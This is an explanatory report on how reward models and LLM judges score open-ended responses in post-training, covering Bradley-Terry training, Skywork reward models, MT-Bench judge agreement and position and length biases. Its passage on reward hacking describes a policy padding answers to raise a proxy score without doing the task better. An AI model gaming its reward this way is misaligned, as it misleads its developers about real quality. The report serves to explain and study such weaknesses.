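# Reward models and LLM judges as proxy rewards for open-ended tasks, and why they score only the final response

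## What is a proxy reward, and why do open-ended tasks need one?

Developers build a chat assistant in two broad phases. They first train a language model to predict the text in a very large collection, then post-train it to follow instructions and give useful answers. Much of post-training is now reinforcement learning, in which the model produces an output, a procedure assigns it a number (the reward), and an algorithm adjusts the model so that outputs like the high-scoring ones become more likely. The model being trained is called the *policy*.

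A *proxy reward* is a score that stands in for the human judgement developers would want but cannot collect for every output. Developers use one for open-ended tasks. A short program can score arithmetic answers, but no program can do this for advice, planning or a short story, and a training run produces far too many outputs for a careful person to read them all. *DeepSeek-R1* (DeepSeek-AI, 2025) reports training one model, R1-Zero, for 10,400 steps with 32 questions per step and 16 outputs per question, which comes to more than five million outputs. Programs did the scoring in that run, which covered maths, code and logic, but the count gives an idea of the scale. For open-ended tasks, the score comes from a *reward model*, a network trained on preferences that returns one number for a prompt and a response, or from an *LLM judge*, a language model that grades or compares responses.

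Reward models and LLM judges usually score only the final response, not the policy's reasoning, so two quite different lines of reasoning can receive nearly the same score. Researchers disagree about how much useful information this discards, and some would deliberately withhold the reasoning from the scorer.

### A week of dinners

Bhaskar, Ye and Chen (2025), in *Language Models that Think, Chat Better*, give meal plans as an example of an open-ended task, one that people reason about routinely. Take this request:

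> Plan seven dinners for the four of us. My daughter has a nut allergy, and I have $90 for the shopping.

Many current models write out some working before they answer. Here it might run like this (an invented example, much shorter than the real thing):

> $90 over seven nights is just under $13 a night. The nut allergy rules out satay and pesto. Bought curry paste and some breads carry nut warnings, so I'll use few packaged foods and say which labels to check. A roast chicken is expensive for one night, but the leftovers make a soup, so I'll count it over two. I'll include fish once, tinned. I estimate the seven nights at $16, $7, $10, $12, $11, $13 and $15. That totals $84, which leaves some slack if prices are higher where they live.

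And then the answer:

> Monday: roast chicken, potatoes and carrots ($16). Tuesday: chicken and rice soup from the leftovers ($7). Wednesday: bean chilli with rice ($10). Thursday: tuna pasta bake ($12). Friday: vegetable omelettes and bread ($11). Saturday: homemade pizza ($13). Sunday: sausage and lentil stew ($15). The total is about $84. The bread, sausages and pizza flour need checking for nut warnings.

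The working is the *reasoning trace*, and the menu, with its note about labels, is the *final response*. Together they make up the *output*. The policy writes the trace first, then writes the final response with both the prompt and the trace as input, so an idea from the trace, such as counting the chicken over two nights, can appear in the menu.

Researchers use these terms inconsistently. "Response" often means the whole output, including the trace, and DeepSeek-AI calls the part written for the user the "summary".

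### What a program can check

A task is *verifiable* when a program can measure an output against a definite standard of correctness. *Beyond Distribution Sharpening* (2026) uses a similar definition, with mathematical solutions and executable code as its examples. If the parent had asked how much of $90 is left after seven dinners at $12 each, the task would be verifiable, because the answer is $6 and a few lines of code can compare the policy's answer with it. DeepSeek-AI trained on maths problems this way. The policy had to put its final answer in a specified format, such as inside a box, so that a rule could find and check it. For competition programming, a compiler ran the policy's code against a set of test cases. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) adds the search for formal proofs, where a proof checker accepts or rejects the result. Training on such checks is usually called reinforcement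 learning with verifiable rewards, or RLVR.

The dinner plan is *open-ended*, meaning it has many acceptable answers and no automatic check of correctness. A program could count the dinners, add up the prices and search for the word "peanut", but seven nights of rice and beans would pass all three checks. The prices are also the policy's own estimates, so a menu listed at $84 may cost $110 in the shop. Nobody has a rule for whether this family would eat these meals, whether a tired parent could cook them on a Wednesday, or whether one line about labels is enough of a precaution for a child with an allergy. *LLM-as-a-Coach* (2026) lists factuality, relevance, completeness, organisation and style among the dimensions of quality in open-ended work. A menu can do well on some of these and badly on others, and there is no agreed way to weigh them against each other.

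*From RLVR to RLSVR* (2026) makes the same point more abstractly. Open-ended tasks have a true objective, the quality of the output, but it can't be observed directly and no verifier for it exists. A reward model, an LLM judge or scoring against a *rubric* (a written list of criteria) only approximates it. The paper argues that this approximation introduces the evaluator's biases, limits the policy to the evaluator's competence and adds a cost for every output scored. The claim about competence is probably too strong, since people and models can often recognise a better menu than they would have written. Still, a policy can hardly learn a distinction that its scorer doesn't make.

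Where a real check exists, there is good reason to prefer it to a proxy. DeepSeek-AI used no reward models in its maths, coding and logic training, partly because of their cost and partly because of *reward hacking*, where a model raises its proxy reward without doing the task better. In the dinner plan example, if the scorer gives longer answers higher marks, the model could add a long, cheerful paragraph under every dish without making the plan any more useful to the parent.

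### From preferences to a trained policy

The established way to train on a proxy reward is *reinforcement learning from human feedback* (RLHF). It starts with a labeller reading a prompt and two responses and picking the better one. Suppose one menu costs $75 and has noodles with crushed peanuts on Tuesday, and the other is the $84 menu above. The labeller picks the $84 menu, and the developers store the prompt, the winner and the loser. Comparing two responses is easier for people than marking each out of ten, and two labellers may well use a ten-point scale differently.

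The labeller can also be a model, in which case researchers call the method reinforcement learning from AI feedback (RLAIF). DeepSeek-AI, for example, used its earlier model DeepSeek-V3 to compare pairs of responses. It ran each comparison four times with the responses in random order, averaged the judgements and kept only the pairs with a clear margin. It also made sure that winners and losers had comparable lengths overall, so that the scorer would not simply learn to judge by length. This left 66,000 pairs.

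Next the developers train the scorer. They usually take a language model and add a component that converts its internal representation of a prompt and response into a single number. Training adjusts the network until the preferred response in a pair tends to get a higher number than the other. The result is a reward model (Bhaskar and colleagues used one from the Skywork family). It is useful because it can score responses that no labeller has seen, including dinner plans for households that are not in the preference data. But its scores for responses unlike its training data are extrapolations, so they may be unreliable.

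The policy is trained only after that. It writes responses to a large stock of prompts, the reward model scores them, and the algorithm makes the higher-scoring ones more likely. Many recipes do this by comparing several outputs for the same prompt. The process repeats for hundreds or thousands of steps. Many recipes also penalise the policy for drifting far from the model it started as, which limits how far it can exploit the reward model's mistakes. No labeller takes part at this stage, so nothing in the loop will correct a mistake the reward model has learned, such as overlooking pesto.

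An LLM judge can take the reward model's place. The developers send a language model the request, the policy's response and some instructions. The instructions might, for instance, tell it to grade the plan from 0 to 9 and give 0 to any plan with nuts in it. A program then turns the reply into the reward. An off-the-shelf judge needs no new preference data, and developers can change what it looks for by rewriting its instructions. LLM judges are also commonly used to test finished models, as in the benchmark MT-Bench. Some developers train the judge. In *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) trained small models to give a grade from 0 to 9, using grades from a larger model that was given rules about following instructions precisely, helpfulness, accuracy and harmlessness. Training a judge makes the distinction between judges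 and reward models less clear, and the paper uses "LLM-judge" for both.

### What the scorer reads

An *outcome reward* depends only on the final response, while a *process reward* depends on the reasoning trace, either step by step or as a whole. For the dinner plan, an outcome reward is a score for the menu. A process reward might give credit for the step that divides $90 by seven, or for how carefully the whole trace considers the allergy. Training can combine the two.

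The terminology also varies here. *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models*, a survey by Liu, Xu and colleagues (2025), uses "outcome reward model" for a model that gives one score to a complete solution, including its reasoning steps, and "process reward model" for one that scores each step separately. This report instead classifies scorers by whether they read the trace, because only a scorer that reads the trace can distinguish between two traces that end in the same menu.

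Keeping the reasoning trace from the scorer takes little engineering. DeepSeek-AI's template has the policy write its reasoning between one pair of markers and its answer between another, and part of the reward depends on following this format. *When Can Model-Free Reinforcement Learning be Enough for Thinking?* (2025) notes that text inside the thinking block is not part of the final response sent to the verifier. Researchers often evaluate finished models in the same way. In *Prompt-Level Reward Specifications for Open-Ended Post-Training* (2026), a fixed parser removes the thinking before any benchmark or outside judge scores the answer, so that the score applies to what a user would get.

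The practice of scoring only the final response is partly historical. Preference-trained reward models came into use around 2022, before current reasoning models, when a policy typically answered directly and there was no separate trace to score. When Bhaskar and colleagues later had policies write a long trace before answering open-ended prompts, they used the same kind of reward model as earlier RLHF and had it score only the response. DeepSeek-AI deliberately scored only the final summary for helpfulness, to emphasize usefulness to the user and interfere as little as possible with the reasoning. For harmlessness, it scored the whole output, including the trace, because harmful content can appear in either part.

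Suppose the policy had produced the same seven dinners from a different trace. It recalls a stock list of cheap family meals, never works out a budget per night, never considers the allergy, and adds the line about labels out of habit. By luck, none of the dishes contains nuts. The scorer receives only the menu, so it gives both outputs the same score, and training reinforces the careless trace as much as the careful one. The difference might only show with the next household, whose child cannot eat eggs or whose budget is $50. Liu, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Rewarding Better Thinking for LLM Preference Alignment*, describe this as a weakness in *credit assignment*, the problem of working out which parts of an output deserve the reward it received. Two different menus could also receive the same score, because, as *LLM-as-a-Coach* points out, many satisfactory but different responses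 can share the maximum score.

### A judge that reasons and a judge that reads the reasoning

A "reasoning judge" is a judge that writes its own reasoning before its verdict, not one that reads the policy's reasoning. Given the dinner plan, such a judge might reason from the menu alone that $7 is plausible because Tuesday's soup uses Monday's chicken, that bread and sausages are the most likely places for traces of nuts, and that the closing note covers both, and then give an 8.

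In experiments that Liu and colleagues ran at Meta, the judges could reason at length before giving each grade, and running them took as many machines as training the policy. The policies answered directly, without a reasoning trace, so the judges had no policy reasoning to read.

Whether a scorer reads the trace is a separate choice. Liu and colleagues at Nankai University give a judge the policy's trace and a checklist of what a good answer to the prompt should take into account. For the dinner plan, the checklist might include the allergy and the budget, and the judge would look for them in the trace. A scorer can also read only the trace. The "Thinking Reward Model" in *Characterizing, Evaluating, and Optimizing Complex Reasoning* (2026) gives each reasoning trace a single score without looking at the final response, and these scores help to pick the best of several candidate outputs.

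A judge that reasons more may well assess the menu better. It might catch a nut warning that a quick grade would miss, or notice that the prices are too low. But if a careful trace and a careless one end in the same seven dinners, a judge that sees only the dinners can't tell the traces apart, however long it reasons.

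## How does a reward model such as Skywork turn a response into a number?

A reward model is usually a chat model with its final layer replaced. An ordinary language model splits text into *tokens* (words or parts of words), represents each token as a long list of numbers, and passes these lists through dozens of layers. Each layer updates a token's list with information from the tokens before it. The final layer then converts the last token's list into a score for every token in the vocabulary, and the model uses these scores to pick the next token. To build a reward model, developers replace that final layer with a much smaller one, the *reward head*, which returns a single number.

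Liu, Zeng and colleagues (2024) did this in *Skywork-Reward* with two existing chat models, Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 2 27B ("B" stands for billions of parameters, the adjustable numbers in a network). Skywork is an AI group at the Chinese company Kunlun. In the usual implementation, the head uses only the last token's list, because that is the only token that comes after the whole prompt and response. In Llama 3.1 8B, this list has 4,096 entries. The head multiplies each entry by a weight and adds up the results to get the reward.

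For the dinner plan, a program would join the parent's request and the menu into one text, run the network once and get back a number such as 2.0. The network generates no text, so the score comes without an explanation. The head starts with random weights, so its first scores are noise, and the scores get their meaning only from training on the preference pairs.

### The Bradley-Terry model

Preference pairs contain no scores, only a chosen response and a rejected one. To get from choices to scores, developers use a model of paired comparisons that the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. It assumes that every response has a hidden strength, and that the chance of a labeller choosing A over B depends only on the difference between their strengths. If a and b are the scores of the two responses, then

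> P(A preferred to B) = eᵃ / (eᵃ + eᵇ) = 1 / (1 + e^−(a − b))

Suppose the reward model gives 2.0 to the $84 menu and 1.0 to the cheaper menu with peanut noodles. The gap is 1.0, so the model predicts that a labeller would choose the $84 menu about 73% of the time. If the gap were 0.1, the prediction would be about 52%.

Training then adjusts the network to make the labellers' actual choices as probable as possible. For each pair, the *loss* (the quantity that training reduces) is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the choice the labeller made:

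> loss = −ln P(chosen preferred to rejected)

| Chosen score minus rejected score | Predicted chance of the labeller's choice | Loss |
|---|---|---|
| −1.0 | 27% | 1.31 |
| 0 | 50% | 0.69 |
| 0.1 | 52% | 0.64 |
| 1.0 | 73% | 0.31 |
| 3.0 | 95% | 0.05 |

The loss never reaches zero, so training always pushes the two scores further apart, but the push weakens as the gap grows. Its strength is proportional to the probability the model gives to the wrong choice. A pair with a gap of −1.0 therefore pushes on the scores about 15 times as hard as a pair with a gap of 3.0, and most of the learning comes from pairs that the model gets wrong or barely right.

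The gap between two scores measures how consistently labellers prefer one response, not how much better it is. If 70 out of 100 labellers would choose the first of two menus, the gap that fits best is about 0.85, whatever their reasons. A misspelt dish name that everyone notices could produce a larger gap than pesto that most labellers overlook, although the pesto matters far more to a child with a nut allergy.

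### Why only differences carry meaning

If the reward model added 10 to its score for every possible answer to the dinner request, the gaps between scores would stay the same, and so would the loss. Liu and colleagues note in their survey that the Bradley-Terry objective constrains only relative differences, not absolute scores. A score of 2.0 for a menu and 4.0 for a poem does not mean that the poem is better, because training never compared the two. Scores for different prompts are probably somewhat related because one network produces them all, but nothing in the loss keeps them comparable.

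This does little harm in training that compares several outputs for the same prompt, because any constant their scores share cancels out. It would matter if a developer wanted to accept every response that scored above 3, whatever the prompt.

Unlike shifting the scores, scaling them changes the predicted preferences. Doubling every score turns a gap of 1.0 into 2.0, which raises the predicted preference from 73% to 88%. The size of a gap is therefore meaningful, as long as the predictions match what labellers choose. Two reward models trained on different data can still put quite different gaps between the same two menus.

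Giving each response one number also ranks all responses in a single order. People might prefer menu A to B for its price, B to C for its variety, and C to A because it is easier to cook, and no three scores can represent these circular preferences. Liu, Zeng and colleagues (2025) say in *Skywork-Reward-V2* that such preferences typically arise in near ties and in subjective tasks with several defensible answers, which include a lot of open-ended work.

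### Skywork-Reward: 80,000 pairs

Developers had often trained reward models on several hundred thousand pairs or more. For the first Skywork models, Liu and colleagues pooled seven public datasets with about 378,000 pairs but kept only 81,973 of them.

Nearly three quarters of these pairs came from Magpie, a family of datasets in which Llama models wrote both the prompts and the responses. An older reward model, ArmoRM, had scored five responses to each prompt. The response with the highest score became the chosen one, and the response with the lowest score became the rejected one, so much of what Skywork-Reward learned was ArmoRM's ranking. GPT-4 labelled another 10% of the pairs, in which the rejected responses look well formed but contain specific errors. These pairs were meant to counter biases such as a preference for length. People labelled the remaining 17%, which concerned helpfulness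 and safety. Maths made up half of the Magpie selection, planning 3.7% and creative writing 1.3%.

The team tested its models on *RewardBench* (2024), a benchmark of chat, reasoning and safety prompts, each paired with one chosen and one rejected response. A reward model gets an item right if it scores the chosen response higher. The 27B model was right on 93.8% and the 8B model on 92.5%, which put them first and seventh on the leaderboard in October 2024. The same base models did slightly worse when trained on all 378,000 pairs (92.6% and 91.8%), and clearly worse when trained on a widely used mixture of 700,000 (88.1% and 86.9%). The team also tried seven alternatives to the Bradley-Terry loss. None beat its average score, though several came within half a point.

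The RewardBench maintainers warned that about 5,000 prompts in the training data might overlap with the test. When the team removed the pairs containing those prompts and retrained, the scores rose by about half a point, so the overlap had probably not inflated the original scores.

### Skywork-Reward-V2: 26 million pairs

For the next generation, Liu and colleagues collected 40 million preference pairs from more than 40 public sources and trained on a curated 26 million. Most of the work went into deciding which labels to trust. They released eight reward models of 0.6B to 8B parameters, built on Llama 3 and Qwen3 and still trained only with the Bradley-Terry objective.

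People helped curate roughly the first million pairs, over eight rounds. Fewer than 20 annotators worked for about nine months and spent between ten seconds and five minutes on each pair. They had to look up factual claims with a search engine and could consult language models, but had to make the decision themselves. In each round, the team trained a reward model on pairs that language models had labelled and tested it on pairs that people had labelled. It then searched the unlabelled pool for pairs similar to those the reward model had got wrong. Several language models labelled these pairs, guided by similar human-labelled examples in their prompts.

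The team filtered the remaining tens of millions of pairs automatically. It trained a separate reward model only on human-verified pairs, then kept each pair whose original label agreed with that model and with either the language models or the best reward model so far.

The human work seems to have been worthwhile. Adding 12 million uncurated pairs did not improve on the starting model. In an experiment on one round of curation, filtering by language models without human examples raised the average benchmark score by only 0.1 points. In another, annotators who saw only the conversation and the two responses raised it by 0.4 points, and annotators who followed the full protocol, with search and other tools, raised it by 3.2 points.

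Even careful labels are uncertain on open-ended tasks. When people relabelled verified pairs without language-model tools, they agreed with the original human label on 81% of objective pairs and 76% of subjective ones. The data also contains few tasks like the dinner plan. Information seeking and coding make up 73% of it, advice 10.9%, creative writing 4.1% and planning 0.62%.

### What the models learned to read

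In *Skywork-Reward-V2*, a response is the assistant's final turn, and neither Skywork paper describes pairs that contain a separate reasoning trace.

The 2024 data almost certainly contains no reasoning traces, because its responses were written by people and by chat models such as GPT-4, Claude 3 Opus and Llama 3.1, which answered directly. The 2025 data may contain some, since by then some public datasets included outputs from reasoning models. However, the paper doesn't describe any step in which anyone compared or graded the traces.

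Many of the responses include working, such as the steps of a maths solution, so the models have learned something about steps written for a reader. A reasoning trace is different because it contains false starts, rejected ideas and corrections. The careful trace for the dinner plan mentions satay and pesto to rule them out. A Skywork model would score that trace just as it would score the menu, but its training gave it little basis for telling whether "satay" there is a sign of care or a mistake. The survey by Liu and colleagues reports that reward models of this type often generalise poorly, including when the format of the reasoning changes. Skywork scores for traces would therefore need testing against human judgements of traces before anyone relied on them.

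### What the benchmarks test

Early benchmarks often paired a strong model's answer with a weak model's, so a reward model could do well by recognising the strong model's style. *RM-Bench* (Liu, Yao et al., 2024) used GPT-4o to write both responses in most pairs, with a subtle error in the rejected one. In one example, a reward model gave 4.48 to a correct sentence about Schrödinger's cat and 4.47 to the same sentence with "superposition" changed to "entanglement". A longer version of the wrong sentence got 4.66. Under the Bradley-Terry model, these scores give the correct sentence about a 50% chance of being preferred to the short wrong one and the long wrong one about a 54% chance of being preferred to the correct one.

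RM-Bench provides every response in three styles: short, detailed, and detailed with formatting such as headings and lists. Its "hard" comparisons give the more elaborate style to the wrong response. Skywork's 8B model from 2024 had the highest average accuracy of nearly 40 reward models, at 70.1%. Its accuracy was 89.0% when the correct response had the more elaborate style, but 46.6% on the hard comparisons, below the 50% expected from guessing. On hard maths comparisons, its accuracy was only 28.4%.

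*RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) makes it harder to score well by guessing. Most of its 1,865 prompts come with one good response and three bad ones, so a random guess is right 25% of the time. About 70% of the prompts are previously unseen requests from real users. The benchmark covers factual accuracy, maths, safety, staying on topic and following precise instructions, such as answering without the letter "u".

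A sixth part, called Ties, is the most relevant to open-ended tasks because its questions have several equally good answers, such as the seven for "Name a color of the rainbow." A reward model should score every correct answer above every wrong one, and the gap between right and wrong answers should be larger than the spread among the right ones. Scores of 3.1 for red, 2.9 for green and 0.5 for brown would pass. If green got 1.2, red would score far above it even though both answers are equally good. By the same standard, two equally good dinner plans should get nearly equal scores, so a small gap isn't necessarily a fault.

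The table shows results Liu and colleagues report for two Skywork models built on Llama 3.1 8B, with GPT-4o as an LLM judge for comparison. The 2024 model is the version retrained without the overlapping prompts. The two Skywork models share a base model and a loss, so most of the difference in their results probably comes from the data.

| Benchmark (% correct) | Skywork 8B, 2024 | Skywork V2 8B, 2025 | GPT-4o as judge |
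|---|---|---|---|
| RewardBench | 93.1 | 96.4 | 86.7 |
| RewardBench 2 | 71.8 | 84.1 | 64.9 |
| RM-Bench | 64.7 | 92.8 | 73.1 |
| PPE Preference | 62.2 | 77.3 | 67.7 |

The V2 model reached 86.5% on RM-Bench's hard comparisons, which suggests that better data can remove much of the bias towards style. Malik and colleagues also list it first on RewardBench 2, with the same 84.1%. But it scored 81.2% on Ties, slightly below the 82.6% of Skywork's 27B model from 2024. Two LLM judges that check responses against written criteria reached about 90% on Ties.

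PPE Preference, from *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* (2024), consists of about 16,000 choices that people made between two chat responses. Of the four benchmarks, it comes closest to testing open-ended taste, and the V2 model scores lowest on it. Part of the shortfall must come from disagreement among people. The other benchmarks mostly use pairs in which one response is plainly wrong, and the RM-Bench team dropped prompts like "How are you feeling today?" because they do not depend on facts. A high score on those benchmarks is good evidence that a reward model can spot an error, but weaker evidence that it can tell which of two acceptable menus a family would prefer.

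*From Verifiable Dot to Reward Chain* (Jiang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) used the V2 8B model as a reward in training and reported that it ranked first on RewardBench as of 24 September 2025. That ranking is now a year old, so newer models may have overtaken it. RewardBench 2 was still in use in June 2026, when *Beyond Rubrics* (2026) tested LLM judges on every part of it except Ties. A high rank does not guarantee a better policy, since *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* found that, among top models, RewardBench scores correlated negatively with training results.

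In 2025, reasoning models were ahead of Skywork on some kinds of judgement. On JudgeBench, a set of difficult pairs in which one response is correct, OpenAI's o3-mini at its highest effort averaged 86.2% and Skywork's V2 8B model 80.0%. The reward model did better on knowledge questions (76.6% against 67.5%), but o3-mini did better on reasoning (89.8% against 75.5%) and got every coding pair right, compared with 78.6% for Skywork. This is probably because a reasoning model can work through the code before judging it, while a reward model has to detect the bug in a single pass through the network.

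## How does an LLM judge score a response, and how far does it agree with people?

An LLM judge scores a response by writing a verdict, which a program then extracts from the text. A few groups had tried this by early 2023, but Zheng, Chiang and colleagues were the first to systematically compare LLM verdicts with human votes, in *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (2023). They wanted a cheap way to evaluate finished chatbots, and developers later used the same kind of prompt to produce rewards.

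MT-Bench is a test with 80 questions, ten in each of eight categories: writing, roleplay, extraction, reasoning, maths, coding, science, and the humanities and social sciences. Every question has a follow-up. For example, one question asks for a travel blog post about Hawaii, and its follow-up asks for a rewrite in which every sentence starts with the letter A.

The team tried three formats. In *pairwise comparison*, the judge reads a question and two answers, then picks the better answer or declares a tie. In *single-answer grading*, it reads one answer and scores it from 1 to 10. *Reference-guided grading* adds a reference solution to the prompt, which is mainly useful for maths. The standard prompts listed helpfulness, relevance, accuracy, depth, creativity and level of detail as criteria. They also included instructions to write a short explanation and then give the verdict in a fixed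 format that a program could find.

For the dinner request, a pairwise judge would compare the $84 menu with the $75 menu that has peanut noodles, while a single-answer judge would grade each menu separately. The number of pairs grows quickly with the number of menus, so 16 menus require 120 pairwise comparisons but only 16 single-answer calls. However, Zheng and colleagues warn that single-answer grading may miss subtle differences and that its scores may shift when developers change the judge.

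### Agreement with and without ties

Six models answered the MT-Bench questions, and GPT-4 judged every pair of answers. Fifty-eight people, mostly graduate students, also cast about 3,000 votes. Agreement here means the chance that two randomly chosen judges, such as GPT-4 and a person or two people, give the same vote on a randomly chosen question.

In the best-known result, GPT-4 agreed with people 85% of the time and people agreed with each other 81% of the time, counting only comparisons in which both sides picked a winner. The table shows the first-turn results with and without ties, and the number of votes used to calculate each figure.

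| | GPT-4 and a person | Two people | Random guessing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both picked a winner | 85% (859) | 81% (479) | 50% |
| Ties included | 66% (1,343) | 63% (721) | 33% |

The second row also counts GPT-4's verdict as a tie if it changed when the two answers swapped places. The 85% figure therefore leaves out more than a third of the comparisons between GPT-4 and people, probably the hardest ones. On the follow-up questions, with ties included, GPT-4 agreed with people 66% of the time and people agreed with each other 67% of the time.

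GPT-4 was thus about as good at predicting one person's vote as another person was. That is a modest standard, because people often disagree. The majority vote matched individual first-turn votes 81% of the time with ties included, and no fixed set of verdicts could have matched those votes more often. This slightly overstates what a judge could achieve, because each person's own vote helped form the majority, but a judge could still do better than 66%.

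Excluding ties, agreement rose from about 70% when the models that wrote the answers were similar in quality to nearly 100% when they differed widely. In training, the judge usually scores several outputs from one policy, which tend to be similar in quality, so the 70% is probably a better guide than the 85%.

People who voted differently from GPT-4 were shown its explanation. They called it reasonable in 75% of cases and were willing to change their vote in 34%. The explanations may have contained points they had missed, or may simply have been persuasive.

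### Order, length and the judge's own style

To measure *position bias*, a preference for an answer because of where it appears, the team had GPT-3.5 answer each first-turn question twice, which gave pairs of very similar answers. Each judge compared every pair in both orders, with a prompt that told it to ignore the order. GPT-4 gave the same verdict both times in 65.0% of cases, GPT-3.5 in 46.2% and Claude-v1 in 23.8%. Claude-v1 favoured whichever answer came first in 75.0% of cases.

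Position bias was worst on open-ended questions. Verdicts stayed the same when the answers were swapped in 86% of maths and coding cases, but only 42% of writing cases and 36% of humanities cases. The bias almost disappeared when one answer was much better. When GPT-4 compared GPT-3.5 with the far weaker LLaMA-13B, it was consistent 98.8% of the time. Two dinner plans from the same policy answer an open-ended request and are close in quality, so order matters most for pairs like these.

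To test for *length bias*, the team took 23 answers that contained a numbered list and inserted a reworded copy of the list before the original. This made each answer longer without adding information. Claude-v1 and GPT-3.5 each judged the padded version better 91.3% of the time, and GPT-4 did so 8.7% of the time.

The evidence that judges favour their own style was weaker. GPT-4 gave its own answers a win rate about 10% higher than people did, and Claude-v1 gave its own about 25% higher, but GPT-3.5 didn't favour itself. The judges also favoured some other models' answers. Zheng and colleagues concluded that they could not establish the effect, because a clean test would require changing an answer's style without changing its quality.

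A judge can also be misled by the answers it reads. In one example, GPT-4 correctly calculated the total price of some books as $280 when it answered the question itself, but as a judge it accepted an answer of $295 and made an arithmetic error that supported it. In a test of ten maths questions, each judged with the answers in both orders, GPT-4 accepted a wrong answer in 14 of 20 cases. Telling it to solve the problem before judging reduced this to 6. Having it solve the problem in a separate prompt, then giving it that solution as a reference, reduced it to 3. A reference is less useful for the dinner plan, because a good menu may look nothing like the reference menu.

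Developers usually correct for position bias by running each comparison in both orders and counting a win only if the same answer wins both times. Otherwise the result is a tie. They can instead randomise the order, which evens out the bias over many comparisons but leaves individual verdicts unreliable. In one experiment, adding three examples of good judgements to the prompt raised GPT-4's consistency from 65.0% to 77.5%, but made each call four times as expensive and left its agreement with people about the same.

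### Judges in 2025 and 2026

*Reliability without Validity* (Norman, Rivera and Hughes, 2026) tested 21 judges from nine providers in March and April 2026, collecting about 541,000 judgements. Length bias on MT-Bench was tiny, with a correlation below 0.011 between the difference in length and the verdict for every judge. This is encouraging, but the study used one prompt and ordinary answers, and a policy in training can learn kinds of padding that ordinary answers do not contain.

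Position bias varied much more. Judges saw every pair in both orders, and the study measured how far the win rate for one position was from 50%. The difference was 0.2 percentage points for Gemini 2.5 Pro, 0.4 for Claude Opus 4.6, 8.3 for GPT-5.4 and 19.2 for Qwen 3 8B. Repeating a question in the same order would not have exposed Qwen's bias, because its verdicts were almost perfectly repeatable. Norman and colleagues switched off built-in reasoning in the models that had it, so judges that reason at length may behave differently.

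A low average can also hide individual verdicts that flip in opposite directions. *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* (2025) found that 25.3% of Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite's verdicts failed to reverse properly when the answers swapped places, as did 44.4% of Qwen3-4B's and 76.2% of Llama 3 8B's. In *mimeo* (2026), the newer and larger Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Terra Pro gave matching verdicts in both orders for only 54% to 88% of pairs, depending on the experiment and what they were judging. Those judges could declare ties, so some mismatches may be between a tie and a narrow win.

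The direction of a judge's position bias can vary. The judges of 2023 mostly favoured the first answer. *BayesJudge* (2026) found that when swapping the order of two text summaries changed the verdict, Claude Haiku 4.5 had chosen the second summary both times in 87% of cases, and GPT-4o-mini in 83%. But in *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026), a small study of 29 questions, GPT-4o-mini favoured the first answer on 21. A developer therefore can't measure a judge's bias once and apply the same correction everywhere.

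Judging each pair in both orders is still the safest remedy for position bias, but it can discard a lot of information. *WARP* (2026) counted inconsistent verdicts as ties, and Claude Sonnet 4's verdicts were ties on 46% of comparisons, though some of these may have been genuine. Norman and colleagues found almost no average position bias in the same model on MT-Bench, so the number of ties probably depends heavily on how similar the answers are.

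### The limits of MT-Bench

On comparisons where people picked a winner, the 21 judges in the 2026 study agreed with the human vote 78.8% to 85.1% of the time. The best judges did about as well as GPT-4 did in 2023 (85%), although the two studies' procedures differed. Three generations of OpenAI models score almost the same on MT-Bench but clearly differ on JudgeBench, whose labels depend on objective correctness.

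| Judge | MT-Bench, agreement without human ties | JudgeBench, agreement with the label |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 83.2% | 66.7% |
| GPT-4.1 | 83.0% | 75.1% |
| GPT-5.4 | 83.6% | 81.2% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 84.8% | 95.6% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 84.9% | 96.4% |

Scores also depend on the set-up. The original *JudgeBench* (2024) paper reported only 56.6% for GPT-4o with a different prompt. Judges have still clearly become better at spotting errors since 2024, but their agreement with human preferences has hardly changed, probably in part because the people who labelled MT-Bench disagree with each other.

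*When AI Benchmarks Plateau* (Akhtar, Reuel et al., 2026) calls a benchmark saturated when it can no longer reliably distinguish the top models and their scores are near the highest observed. It found that 29 of 60 benchmarks were saturated. Similarly, MT-Bench can still identify a weak judge, such as GPT-5.4-mini at 78.8%, but it cannot reliably rank the leading ones. As a test of chatbots, it gave LLaMA-13B an average of 2.61 out of 10 and GPT-4 an average of 8.99 in 2023. It can therefore still tell a poor chatbot from a competent one, but a chatbot better than the original GPT-4 can score only about one point higher.

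Norman and colleagues argue that percentages like 85% flatter judges, and prefer *Cohen's kappa*, which corrects for chance:

> kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Kappa measures agreement corrected for chance, so a judge that guesses gets 0 and a perfect judge gets 1. The 21 judges got between 0.38 and 0.51 on MT-Bench, and the paper equates 85% agreement with a kappa of about 0.48. The correction for chance can't fully explain the difference between those two figures, because 85% agreement would give a kappa of 0.78 if random agreement is one third. The percentages leave out comparisons that people rated as ties, and the kappa values probably include them. A kappa of 0.48 would then correspond to about 65% agreement, almost the same as the 66% that GPT-4 reached with ties included in 2023.

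### From a verdict to a reward

Training needs one number for each response. With single-answer grading, the simplest method is to use the judge's score. If a judge gives the $84 menu 8 on a scale from 0 to 9, a program extracts the 8 from the judge's text and returns it, or returns 8/9 ≈ 0.89 if the developers want rewards between 0 and 1. This *pointwise score* takes one judge call per response and avoids position bias between two answers, but it is too coarse to rank decent menus if the judge gives them all an 8.

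An *expected score* is finer. Before a language model writes a score, it assigns a probability to every possible next token. Developers can read the probabilities of the ten digits, rescale them to add up to 1, and take the average score weighted by probability:

> reward = 0 × P(0) + 1 × P(1) + … + 9 × P(9)

Suppose the judge gives the $84 menu a 20% chance of a 7, a 50% chance of an 8 and a 30% chance of a 9. The reward is the expected score, 1.4 + 4.0 + 2.7 = 8.1. For another menu, the chances might be 40%, 50% and 10%, which gives 7.7, even though the most likely score is 8 for both. This method requires the token probabilities, which Norman and colleagues note that most of the providers in their study don't expose. The extra decimals may not reflect real differences in quality or help train a better policy.

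Pairwise verdicts need another step, since "A is better" is not yet a score for A. Developers can compare each response with the others for the same prompt and calculate its *win rate*, counting a tie as half a win:

> reward = (wins + ½ × ties) / number of comparisons

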